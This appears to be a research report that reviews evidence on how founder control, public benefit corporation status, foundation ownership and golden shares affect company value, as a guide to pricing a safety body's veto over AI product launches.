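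So founder control may cost shareholders money mainly by preventing sales of the company, though even this is open to doubt. An older study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka looked at 142 companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar companies that had not switched. Adams and Ferreira explain how this could happen. An owner who must sell a large block of shares to hand over control can hold out for a high price, because he knows more than the buyer about what the shares are worth. If a small block carries control, the two sides have to agree on a price for fewer shares.

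The average effect of dual-class shares on a company's value still seems to be unknown. The evidence that the effect changes with a company's age is harder to dismiss, because the pattern has now appeared in several samples.

### What is a vote worth?

Another way to value control is by what buyers pay for it. Dyck and Zingales found an average premium of 14 percent in sales of controlling stakes. This premium reflects private benefits, since a buyer who expected none would have no reason to pay more than the shares were worth.

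Small numbers of votes are often worth very little. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has publicly traded shares with one vote each and others with none, while its founders hold ten-vote shares that give them a majority. The two traded classes usually sell within a percent or two of each other, and the non-voting shares have sometimes been more expensive. This price gap does not show whether founder control lowers the value of both classes. If founder control reduced the value of every share from $100 to $90, both traded classes would sell for $90, because public votes cannot outweigh the founders' votes, and the gap would be zero.

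Extra votes also add little to what a shareholder receives in a takeover if the buyer has to pay everyone the same price per share. In every takeover in the study by Bauguess and his co-authors, holders of both classes received the same price per share.

Changes in the gap can still be somewhat informative. Kim and Michaely found that it was about 3.8 percentage points larger at companies that had been listed for more than twelve years, which they think is because controllers extract more as companies age. Adams and Ferreira point out that insiders' stakes also shrink with time, which makes outsiders' votes more likely to decide an outcome and therefore more valuable. Both explanations predict a larger gap at older companies, but only the first implies that shareholders are worse off.

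### Should founder control expire?

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that permanent control by founders is indefensible. In their view, a founder's vision is most valuable when a company is young and becomes less valuable as the company matures or the world changes. Founders also have less to lose from bad decisions as they sell their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause under which, after a fixed number of years, shareholders other than the controller would vote on whether to keep the special shares.

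Private benefits of control also explain why founders will not give up dual-class shares themselves. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a $10 billion company and gets $100 million of private benefit from controlling it. Unifying the shares would raise the company's value by 5 percent, or $500 million, but the founder would refuse because he would gain only $50 million and lose the $100 million benefit. Shareholders as a group would have gained five times what he would lose. He would agree only if the company's value rose by more than $1 billion, and a founder with a smaller stake would need a larger increase. Only 18 percent of the companies that Cremers and his co-authors followed had unified their shares within nine years of listing, and most of those did so early.

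Defenders of founder control say that it protects projects that take years to pay off. Banerjee and Masulis (2017) offer a theoretical argument that a founder who has to issue voting shares to fund a new project may turn it down, even if it would make everybody richer, because he could lose control of the company. He can accept the project if he issues non-voting shares instead. The older study of companies that switched to dual-class shares offers some support. Where insiders then sold at least 2 percent of the company's equity, profits and investment rose relative to others in the industry, presumably because the insiders took more risks with less of their own wealth at stake.

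A fixed expiry date on dual-class shares also ends the control of good founders along with bad ones. Sharfman (2019), in *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures*, opposes making expiry dates compulsory. A defence of founder control published in Fortune (2026) after the SpaceX listing argues that critics propose limits of seven, ten or fifteen years without good evidence for any of them.

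The pattern with age supports each side for a different period. The premium in the first six years is consistent with the view that protecting a founder's plans is valuable, and a ban on dual-class shares would have put that premium at risk. The later discount suggests that the protection usually lasts too long, but it is an average, so it is weak evidence about a company whose main project takes fifteen years. The shareholder vote that Bebchuk and Kastiel propose would suit such a company better than automatic expiry, because shareholders who still believed in the project could extend the founder's control. Cremers and his co-authors suggest holding the vote no earlier than the seventh year.

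Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tested expiry dates more directly in 2018. His staff examined 157 companies that listed with dual-class shares over about 15 years, of which 86 gave insiders permanent control and 71 had sunset clauses. IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018) reports that he accepted founder control could help for a limited time. Seven or more years after listing, however, the companies with permanent control traded at a discount to those with sunset clauses. Because this test compares dual-class companies only with one another, it avoids some of the problems caused by differences between them and ordinary companies.

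Comparing companies with and without sunset clauses can't isolate the clauses' effect, because founders choose whether to accept them. A founder who expects shareholders to want to keep him can safely agree to a sunset clause, while one who plans to enrich himself will resist it. Companies with sunset clauses might therefore do better even if the clauses had no effect, and Jackson warned against reading his results as proof of causation. Many existing clauses are also weak. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset provision, but most provisions took effect only if the controller chose to sell or transfer shares.

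### Will investors refuse to buy?

Big investors have often said they dislike unequal voting rights. When Google announced plans to list in 2004, an official at the pension manager TIAA-CREF said Google's shares deserved "a substantial discount". *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* cites research by Li, Ortiz-Molina and Zhao which found that institutions hold considerably less of dual-class companies than of others. This reluctance affects the price only if other investors don't buy the shares instead.

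Companies that run share indices tried to turn this dislike into a rule. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public in March 2017. That July, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred further companies with several share classes from joining the S&P 500 and its indices of smaller companies, although existing members such as Alphabet could stay. FTSE Russell chose a milder rule, requiring outside shareholders to hold more than 5 percent of the votes (FindKnowDo, *SEC Commissioner Questions Perpetual Dual-Class Stock Ownership Structures*). A founder with ten-vote shares would have to own about two-thirds of the company to fail that test, so the rule mostly affects companies that give the public hardly any votes.

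Funds that track the S&P 500 do not buy shares excluded from the index, so other investors have to hold them. Founders evidently thought this penalty was acceptable. In Adams and Ferreira's main sample, the share of newly listed companies with dual-class stock reached nearly 40 percent in 2020 and 2021, while the S&P ban was in force.

S&P lifted its ban on adding dual-class companies to the index in April 2023. Funds that track the index must buy a new member at the market price, whatever they think of its governance. Active investors can still mark the shares down, but the index funds' steady demand works against them. The episode suggests that threatening to withhold index money will do little to discourage founder control. It is less clear how much money the ban cost the excluded companies, because excluded and included companies usually differ in other ways too.

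Some investors want a powerful founder. Adams and Ferreira quote a Bloomberg report about a small investor in SpaceX who was "willing to overpay" just to be part of the company. Other investors can now buy funds that exclude every company connected with Musk. If there are enough enthusiasts, a company can sell shares at a good price despite pension funds' objections.

### From founders to safety bodies

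A committee that can only stop product releases cannot spend the company's cash, raise the chief executive's pay or buy unrelated businesses, so investors have no reason to discount the company's shares as much as they discount those of founder-controlled companies.

Taken literally, the finding that companies are worth more when the people in control own more of them would predict a very large discount for a company controlled by a safety body, if its members own no shares. But part of the harm from a small stake is that it gives controllers more reason to enrich themselves at the company's expense, which is not a danger if the safety body's members cannot do so. A small stake also shields controllers from the losses their mistakes cause, and members who own nothing are more shielded than any founder. If a needless delay costs a company $2 billion, a founder with 10 percent loses $200 million,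 while these members lose nothing. They may even have a personal reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for an accident but would probably never hear about a safe product they had held back.

There is little reason to expect a committee's veto over product launches to lose value as a company ages, as a founder's control usually does. A founder's incentives weaken when he sells shares, which can't happen to a committee that owns none. If the company's products become more dangerous over time, the veto could be worth most to shareholders when the company is older, and a seven-year sunset clause would end it just then. The committee could also become careless or fall under the managers' influence, but a way to replace its members would be a better remedy than ending its veto.

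The takeover evidence is more relevant to trustees who control the board. If founder control really halves the chance of a takeover, trustees who can refuse a sale might have a similar effect, and investors would lose the premium a buyer would have paid. A committee with power only over releases would not block a sale directly, but a buyer who could not remove it might offer less. Studies of share classes cannot show how often such a committee will stop a launch or how long each delay will be.

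## Does benefit-corporation status lower a company's value?

Investors keep all their votes when a company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the change should lower the company's value much less than a founder's permanent control would. Venture capital firms have backed hundreds of PBCs, usually with smaller sums than they put into ordinary start-ups, but the funding data do not show whether they also paid less for each share. Few PBCs have listed on a stock exchange, so comparing their valuations with those of other companies could easily miss a discount of 10 or even 20 percent.

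### What the law requires

Delaware's law matters most, because venture-backed PBCs usually incorporate there. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' returns and other people's interests. The law sets no weights for these, so directors decide how much profit to give up, if any.

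A director who is well informed and has no conflict of interest meets this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. Directors who fail to strike a balance are also unlikely to pay damages, because the law does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless they had a conflict or the charter says otherwise.

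Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. At a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, listing cuts the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, but they can claim for injuries under ordinary law.

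A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on its goals and its progress towards them, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Companies have often neglected such duties. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) cites a study of benefit corporations, the similar form that other states offer, in which only 8 percent of the sample had produced a report.

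In 2020, Delaware made it easier for companies to become benefit corporations or give up that status. Before then, holders of two-thirds of the shares had to approve either change, according to legal materials from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The Delaware General Assembly's original act also gave shareholders who objected to a conversion appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. If holders of 10 percent of a $10 billion company had used these rights, the company would have had to pay them about $1 billion.

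A company can now adopt or drop benefit-corporation status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its outstanding shares (Fisch and Solomon 2021, *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*). An investor with 35 percent of the votes could once have stopped a company from dropping the status, but no longer can.

### Why the form cannot block a launch

Suppose an AI company is a PBC, and its safety staff warn the board that a new model has a one in 100 chance of causing a $400 billion accident. The directors weigh the warning against the model's profits and its value to users, and approve the launch. PBC status gives nobody the power to overrule them. The people at risk cannot sue under the PBC law. A shareholder with a large enough stake can, but would have to convince a court that no sensible person would have approved the launch. That is difficult if the directors studied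 the danger and recorded their reasons.

A broad purpose makes the shareholder's case even harder. According to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could cite those words to justify either withholding a dangerous model or releasing it before a less careful rival takes the lead.

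Benefit-corporation status helps directors justify stopping a launch to shareholders who complain about lost sales, but directors of ordinary companies already have much of this protection. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. An article in Lawfare notes that this rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway, although other norms and practices push them towards profit.

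*A Strong First Step* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that PBC boards that take their duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. Such a board might well cancel a dangerous launch, but the decision would be voluntary, and shareholders could replace the board with a less careful one.

Fisch and Solomon argue that this power to replace the board makes a PBC much like any other company. They also read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of the statements too vague to have legal force, or even to help outsiders judge whether managers were keeping to the mission. In their view, a PBC's commitment to its mission is limited by its shareholders' willingness to support it.

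Etsy, an online marketplace, is an example of what shareholders can do. It was already publicly traded, held a social certification from the non-profit B Lab, and intended to become a public benefit corporation. When it missed its earnings targets, activist investors forced it to give up both the certification and the plan. Becoming a public benefit corporation would not have taken away the votes that gave those investors their influence.

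### How venture capital firms treat PBCs

Dorff and his co-authors searched Delaware's full list of PBCs for companies that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. They found 295, which had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Ten companies received over half the money, led by the insurer Lemonade with $480 million. Venture capital firms made more than 50,000 investments in the same period, so PBCs accounted for a little over 1 percent of them.

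PBCs did not have to rely on investors with a social mission. Dorff and colleagues ranked investors by the total size of the rounds they joined, and nine of the top ten were conventional profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. But PBCs raised less money per round, and the gap was widest among more mature start-ups:

| Funding stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
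|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) still raised smaller rounds after Dorff and colleagues adjusted for funding stage, industry, year and the company's age. Investors may have limited their risk by putting less money into an unfamiliar legal form, but Dorff and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible. The later-stage figure for PBCs comes from only 75 deals, compared with 4,357 for other companies.

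The size of a funding round alone doesn't show how highly investors valued the company. An investor who pays $5 million for 10% of a company values it at $50 million, and so does one who pays $20 million for 40%. Smaller rounds could mean that investors valued PBCs less, that they bought smaller stakes, or that the companies needed less money. The comparison also leaves out investors who had never backed a PBC, including any who refuse to, so it may understate investors' dislike of the form.

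Some investors may have accepted PBC status despite disliking it. Annual venture investment in the United States grew from $7.3 billion in 1995 to nearly $120 billion in 2018, while average returns fell. Dorff and his co-authors take this as a sign that promising start-ups had become scarce relative to the money available to invest in them. A founder with several offers can demand PBC status, just as he can demand extra votes.

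PBCs that sell to consumers raised an average of $13.7 million each from investors, about twice as much as other PBCs. Customers may reward a company for a promise they believe, as the theory of trust predicts. Or these companies may have been "purpose washing", advertising a mission while pursuing only profit. Either way, an investor who expects the label to increase sales has little reason to demand a discount for it.

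### Why listed companies cannot settle the question

Fisch and Solomon counted four listed PBCs in early 2021. Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed in 2017, and Lemonade and the food company Vital Farms followed in 2020. The fourth, the software company Veeva, was already listed when it became a PBC. Coursera, which offers online courses, and the glasses retailer Warby Parker joined them later in 2021.

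Shares of Lemonade, a public benefit corporation (PBC), rose 139 percent on their first day of trading. Its legal form evidently did not deter investors, but the rise does not measure how they valued that form. A rise that large means the sellers and their bankers underestimated demand. The shares might have closed higher or lower if Lemonade had been a conventional corporation. The returns of Vital Farms, Coursera and Warby Parker have the same limitation, because each company's price included its PBC status from the first trade.

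Veeva's conversion in January 2021 is a better test because investors had already priced the company as an ordinary corporation. Veeva was the first member of the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, to become a PBC. The law required approval from holders of a majority of its shares, so the holders of most of the voting power evidently accepted whatever cost they expected.

One company's price reaction could reveal only a large discount. If Veeva's shares typically moved by 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons, the conversion would have had to move them by about 4 percent to stand out. Well before the vote, investors might also have expected the plan to pass.

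A comparison of valuations would face a similar problem. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found only 19 PBCs that had listed, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. He matched each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size that had been listed for as long, but he compared their charters, not their valuations.

If the value of each of the same 19 companies typically differed from that of its matches by 50 percent for unrelated reasons, the average discount would have a standard error of about 11 percent. Only a discount of more than about 23 percent would then stand out clearly from chance, and detecting a 5 percent discount would take around 400 PBCs. A few more listings, including Anthropic's in November 2026, make little difference to these figures.

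The 19 companies also differ in how firmly they commit to their purpose. Dammann looked for charter terms that make the purpose harder to abandon, such as stricter rules for amending the charter and protection of the board from shareholder pressure. Some PBCs had several of these terms, while others had none. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have them, so a weak charter may reflect inexperienced lawyers more than an insincere founder. An average discount across all 19 would therefore mix companies that are constrained by their purpose with companies that are barely constrained at all. Comparing companies with strong and weak charters would be more informative, but it would split a tiny sample.

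### How xAI left the form

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ended its benefit-corporation status in May 2024 without any public announcement. It had registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit in March 2023 and become a benefit corporation that April, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). The institute's timeline includes no reason for ending the status.

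xAI dropped a stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It also no longer had to meet Nevada's legal requirements for a yearly outside assessment of its social impact and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

Few outsiders seem to have noticed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI still called itself a Nevada benefit corporation as late as May 2025, a year after the status had ended. OpenAI (2025) also incorrectly described xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing that April. News of the change came out only in August 2025.

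When asked in court in 2026 whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

xAI's exit provides no estimate of a discount, because the company was private and had no public share price that could react. Its investors may have known about the change and welcomed it. But if customers and staff had valued the status highly, somebody would probably have checked whether xAI still had it.

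### Do investors like the purpose, or ignore it?

A small discount for PBC status, like a small discount for a veto, is ambiguous. Investors may think the purpose does no harm, or they may expect directors to ignore it whenever it becomes expensive. If a 0.2 percent discount for PBC status reflects a 1 percent chance of losing 20 percent of the company's value, a launch veto certain to cause the same loss would lower the share price by 20 percent.

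There is some evidence that investors like companies with a purpose. Dammann cites a McKinsey survey in which a quarter of respondents said they would pay 20 to 50 percent more for a company with a good environmental and social record. But the question concerned a company's record, not its legal form, and people who say they would pay extra often don't. The chief executive of Allbirds, a shoe company that investors valued at $1.4 billion, called PBC status "a win-win for shareholders and for the environment", though Allbirds had an obvious interest in promoting its own structure.

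There is stronger evidence that investors do not expect the public-benefit purpose to constrain a company. Investors can vote to drop it, outsiders cannot enforce it, and most of the largest PBCs define it vaguely. xAI could drop it without its opponent in court noticing. Conventional venture capital firms could reasonably invest assuming that a PBC would behave like any other company when large profits were at stake. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

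A small discount for PBC status is therefore poor evidence that investors would discount a launch veto only slightly. The status would constrain a company more if supporters of its mission controlled the votes. If a foundation held 51 percent of the votes, the other shareholders could not drop the public-benefit purpose or remove directors who put it ahead of profit.

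## What happens when a foundation or charitable trust holds control?

Foundations and charitable trusts have controlled some large companies for more than a century. Their control is the closest long-running precedent for a mission lock, because the controller has a stated purpose and no private owner. In normal times, investors seem to value such companies no less than others. But when the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey planned to sell in 2002, the share price rose by a quarter in one day, and most of the gain disappeared once the trustees changed their minds.

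### How a foundation controls a listed company

Foundation control is especially common in Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations and 70 percent of its stock market by value. A founder usually sets up the foundation near the end of his career and gives it a controlling stake, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The foundation's directors normally choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor a hostile bidder can remove them. The brewer Carlsberg is an extreme exception, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the foundation that controls it.

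Most of these foundations exist partly to look after the company. Hansmann and Thomsen quote a typical charter, from the foundation that owns the paint maker Hempel. It requires the foundation's directors to first secure the company's future "on a sound business and economic basis", and then allows them to give surplus profits to good causes. A safety body has a harder job because its purpose can conflict with the company's success.

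The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77 percent of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28 percent of the shares. Through a holding company, it owns all the A shares, which make up about 24 percent of the company and carry ten times as many votes each as the B shares that the public can buy. It also owns B shares that make up another 4 percent. The Carlsberg Foundation has a similar proportion of the votes in Carlsberg with roughly 30 percent of the shares.

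The wedge between voting rights and cash-flow rights is about 49 percentage points at Novo Nordisk, while for insiders at American dual-class companies it averaged about 20. If foundations behaved like founders, investors should discount foundation-controlled companies heavily.

### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to perform poorly. According to *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023), the owners have no personal profit motive, the companies may face a higher cost of capital because they cannot spread their risks, and managers need not fear a takeover.

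In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2004) tested the prediction on 171 companies listed in Copenhagen from 1996 to 1999. The 20 companies controlled by foundations did at least as well as the rest in accounting profits, Tobin's Q and risk-adjusted share returns.

The share returns provide little evidence for or against a governance discount, since any discount was probably already in the price by 1996. Tobin's Q could show such a discount, but 20 companies are too few to detect a small one. Hansmann and Thomsen add that good comparisons are difficult in Denmark, because in several industries the foundation-owned companies are much larger than any investor-owned rival.

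*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) avoids some of these problems with an international sample. It covers 296 listed companies between 2001 and 2020, including 97 in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20 percent of the votes. Schröder and Thomsen matched these 97 with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The average Tobin's Q was 1.63 for the foundation-owned companies and 1.32 for the others, and the gap grew to about 0.5 after adjustment for debt, age and other differences. The foundation-owned companies also earned more on their assets, 12.1 percent a year against 10.0 percent.

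The premium for a typical foundation-owned company is probably much smaller than 0.5. Schröder and Thomsen also estimated a premium of 0.14 at the 75th percentile of valuations and 0.065 at the 25th. A few companies with exceptional valuations probably account for most of the average.

It is also unclear whether foundations cause good performance, because founders of thriving companies are more likely to create a foundation than founders of failing ones. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder could have foreseen a company's fortunes for that long. They also found the strongest results among the oldest foundations. But survival could produce the same pattern, because a foundation whose company collapsed after 20 years would not be in the data. The old foundations that remain are the ones that chose or managed their companies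 well. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership is financially competitive. Their funders include the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so confirmation by researchers without such support would be useful.

*Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* is less favorable, finding that foundation-owned companies perform somewhat worse financially than similar family firms. Still, none of these studies found a discount close to what a 49-point wedge would suggest.

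Foundations and founders seem to treat acquisitions differently. Masulis and his co-authors found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions by dual-class companies when insiders' voting rights far exceeded their cash-flow rights. In Schröder and Thomsen's data, foundation-owned companies' shares beat the market by 1.4 percent over the 11 trading days around an acquisition announcement, compared with 0.7 percent for other companies. This may be because foundation directors have little to gain personally from running a larger business.

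Foundation-owned companies are also cautious. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn found that they replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Low debt makes bankruptcy less likely, which benefits everyone who depends on the company. But long survival is not always good for shareholders, because a company also survives when its foundation turns down a buyer who would have paid far more than the market price.

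### How foundation boards supervise

Foundation directors receive fixed pay, so they gain nothing when the company does well. Those who oversee listed companies earn about a third as much as listed-company directors. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore looked for another reason why so many foundation directors supervise effectively. They compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, so they didn't have to find similar investor-owned companies. They scored each foundation on how far its structure made its directors "virtual owners", people who would see the company's decisions much as its founder would. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better.

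In an earlier paper, Hansmann and Thomsen found a similar relationship between a company's performance and the "managerial distance" between its managers and the foundation's board. Distance may help because managers find it harder to win over directors who do not work alongside them. Directors may also take pride in standing in for the founder. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but Hansmann and Thomsen think only pride in the role could explain why companies without profit-seeking owners do so well.

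Either explanation is a reason to keep a safety body separate from the managers it supervises. But the score measures how strongly a foundation's structure focuses attention on the company's performance, especially its profits, so a high score doesn't show that directors would stop a profitable product.

### Hershey's blocked sale

The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a boarding school for children from poor families. In 2002 it owned 32 percent of the Hershey Company and had 77 percent of the votes. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) argues that the school's dependence on the company had long made managers timid. After the Second World War, when demand for chocolate was booming, Milton Hershey's successor rationed the company's products and built silos to store cocoa beans instead of expanding its factories. He feared that swings in cocoa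 prices would hurt the trust.

Hershey shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion, which left the school heavily exposed to one company. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charitable trusts, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. On July 25, 2002, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake.

Residents of Hershey protested because they expected a buyer to cut jobs and close factories. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, although he conceded that the trust had too much of its money in one company. On September 4 the judge issued a temporary injunction, finding that a sale would probably eliminate local jobs and that the trust already had more income than the school needed.

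The trustees appealed and continued to take bids. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On the night of September 17, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The share price followed the prospects of a sale closely:

| Date in 2002 | News | Closing share price | Abnormal return |
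|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | None yet | $62.50 | n/a |
| July 25 | Trustees plan to sell | $78.30 | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Judge blocks the sale for now | $72.51 | −4.7% |
| September 5 | Trustees appeal | $74.30 | +3.0% |
| September 18 | Trustees have given up | $65.00 | −11.8% |

The effect was large enough to detect at a single company. Over the 100 trading days before the announcement, the unexplained part of Hershey's daily return had a standard deviation of about 1.2 percent, and the rise on July 25 was 21 times that. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually that day, and allowing for this reduces Hershey's gain to 22.6 percent. Klick and Sitkoff also compared the results with 600 randomly chosen days. The announcement and the cancellation stood out clearly, but a move as large as the one on the day of the injunction would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time.

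The shares fell less on September 18 than they had originally risen because investors had been losing confidence in the sale for weeks, and the price had already dropped from a peak of $79.49 to $73.81. The shares also settled slightly above their July price. Klick and Sitkoff suspect that the episode frightened Hershey's managers into running the company better, though they cannot prove it.

By one estimate, blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including $850 million that belonged to the trust. The estimate is somewhat too high because it applies the 25.5 percent gain to the company's value after the rise, $10.7 billion. Applying the gain to the previous day's value of about $8.5 billion gives a loss of $2.2 billion, including about $700 million for the trust.

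A completed sale might have been worth more than that, since investors could not be sure in July that the sale would happen. If they expected shares to be worth $89 with a sale and $62.50 without one, a price of $78.30 would imply a 60 percent chance of a sale. The full gain would be $26.50 a share, or about $3.6 billion. However, Klick and Sitkoff are reluctant to rely on Wrigley's bid because Wrigley's managers may have been willing to overpay for a larger company.

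Fisher's power resembled a launch veto more closely than the trust's did. He had no financial stake in the company, he acted for people outside it, and he opposed a specific decision that those in charge wanted to make. His challenge succeeded before the appeal court ruled. Legal experts had expected the court to lift the injunction, but the trustees had already faced weeks of public anger and their chairman had received death threats. Investors who price a veto from its legal terms alone could therefore underestimate its force.

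A Pennsylvania law passed that November made such sales much harder. Trustees in a similar position must notify the attorney general before they sell control and, if the attorney general objects, prove that the sale is necessary to protect the company or the trust. But preventing a sale did not protect Hershey's workers for long. In 2007 the company announced that it would cut 1,500 jobs, or 12 percent of its workforce, and open a factory in Mexico.

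### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in 2025 to change the company's leadership. Novo Nordisk had lost more than half its market value since the middle of 2024, as its American rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In October 2025, chair Helge Lund and six other directors announced that they would leave because the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than they did. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company in November. The other shareholders owned 72 percent of the company but did not have enough votes to block his appointment.

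The share price fell slightly on the news, by no more than it often moved for unrelated reasons. Investors already knew that the foundation controlled the board. Some may have hoped that new directors would revive the company while others worried about losing independent ones, and these reactions could have cancelled out. The new arrangement also put the same person in charge of the foundation's board and the company's, which reduces the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with better performance.

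Sørensen complained that the old board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market. The foundation was therefore acting like an impatient investor, so the small price reaction is poor evidence of how investors would respond if the foundation used the same votes to hold back a profitable drug.

### Why Hershey and Denmark give different answers

The Danish studies compare companies while investors expect the foundation to keep control, whereas Hershey's share price jumped because investors suddenly expected the trust to give it up. Both results could therefore be true of the same company.

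Suppose an ordinary company's business is worth $100 a share, and investors see a 20 percent chance that somebody will buy it for $130. That possibility adds $6, so the shares trade at $106 (ignoring the time until the sale). A foundation controls a similar company and will never sell it, which removes the $6, but the foundation's patience makes the business itself worth $106. Comparing the two companies' valuations would therefore show no discount. If the foundation unexpectedly agreed to sell for $130, that company's shares would still jump by 23 percent.

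Shares in ordinary companies also rise when a buyer appears, so Hershey's gain does not prove that the trust had managed the company badly. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that investors may have expected better managers, savings from a merger or a buyer who would overpay, but they argue that the trustees passed up money in any of these cases. That is a fair criticism of trustees who were supposed to provide for a school, but it is less persuasive when a controller's purpose is to keep a company independent, because refusing a high price is then part of its job.

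Investors should expect a cost like Hershey's only from a body that can prevent a sale, such as trustees who elect most of the board. The cost also depends on how likely a buyer is to appear. If a company is too large for anyone to afford, or competition authorities would never let a rival buy it, the power to refuse a sale costs shareholders little.

### Does it matter whether the controller owns shares?

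Unlike a safety body without shares, most of these foundations own a large part of the company they control, so they share the cost of a needless delay. Novo Nordisk's foundation would bear 28 percent of that cost, money it could have spent on medical research. Investors can therefore expect a foundation with a large stake to take their losses more seriously than a safety body with the same powers but no shares.

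However, the foundation's directors do not bear that loss themselves. The stake influences them only if they care about the foundation's income, and a very rich foundation may not need more of it. Hershey's trust had so much money that blocking the sale posed no immediate threat to its school, which had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Klick and Sitkoff argue that this surplus weakened the pressure on trustees to get the most from their shares.

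A stake can also make a controller more cautious than other shareholders would like. Suppose a new product is equally likely to raise a company's value by 30 percent or lower it by 20 percent. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies would welcome the average gain of 5 percent. A trust with 57 percent of its wealth in that one company could lose about 11 percent of everything it owns, so it might refuse. The same fear led Hershey to keep silos full of cocoa beans.

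A financial stake makes a foundation a less reliable guardian of the public when most of a product's danger falls on outsiders. A foundation that pays for its grants with the company's dividends has a reason to approve a profitable product that might harm the public, and investors may like that. A trust without shares doesn't have this conflict, but investors have to rely on its judgment rather than on a shared financial interest.

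Existing research gives little guidance on how large a foundation's stake should be. In a supplementary test, Schröder and Thomsen found that performance worsened as the foundation's share of the equity rose to between 20 and 25 percent, then improved. They add that profitability seems to peak at around 50 percent, which does not fit a simple U-shaped curve. Novo Nordisk has had long success even though its foundation's 28 percent stake is close to the level at which the test found the worst performance.

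These studies also offer almost no evidence about controllers with no equity. A company recorded with a zero foundation stake is normally an ordinary company rather than one a foundation controls through votes alone. The Danish results are therefore a better guide to OpenAI's foundation, which owns 26 percent of the business, than to Anthropic's trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

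## What do golden shares cost shareholders?

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto without a real financial stake, so it resembles a safety body without equity more closely than a foundation with a quarter of the shares does. Shareholders have clearly lost money when golden shares kept buyers away. Their losses from a government's power to block business decisions would be more relevant to a launch veto, but there is no reliable estimate of them.

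### How a golden share works

British governments pioneered the golden share in the 1980s while selling state-owned companies. They usually kept one special share, sometimes with a face value of £1, and wrote its powers into the company's articles of association. Other governments, such as Italy's and Spain's, gave themselves similar powers by law without keeping a share. *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the consultancy Oxera for the European Commission, covers both kinds. The Commission counted 141 European companies subject to such powers in 2004.

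Some golden shares restrict who can own the company, for example by capping any investor's votes at 15 percent. Others restrict what managers can do, with a veto over mergers, sales of important assets or the closure of the business. The golden share in BAA, which ran Britain's largest airports, did both. More recent agreements also cover factory closures and moving jobs abroad.

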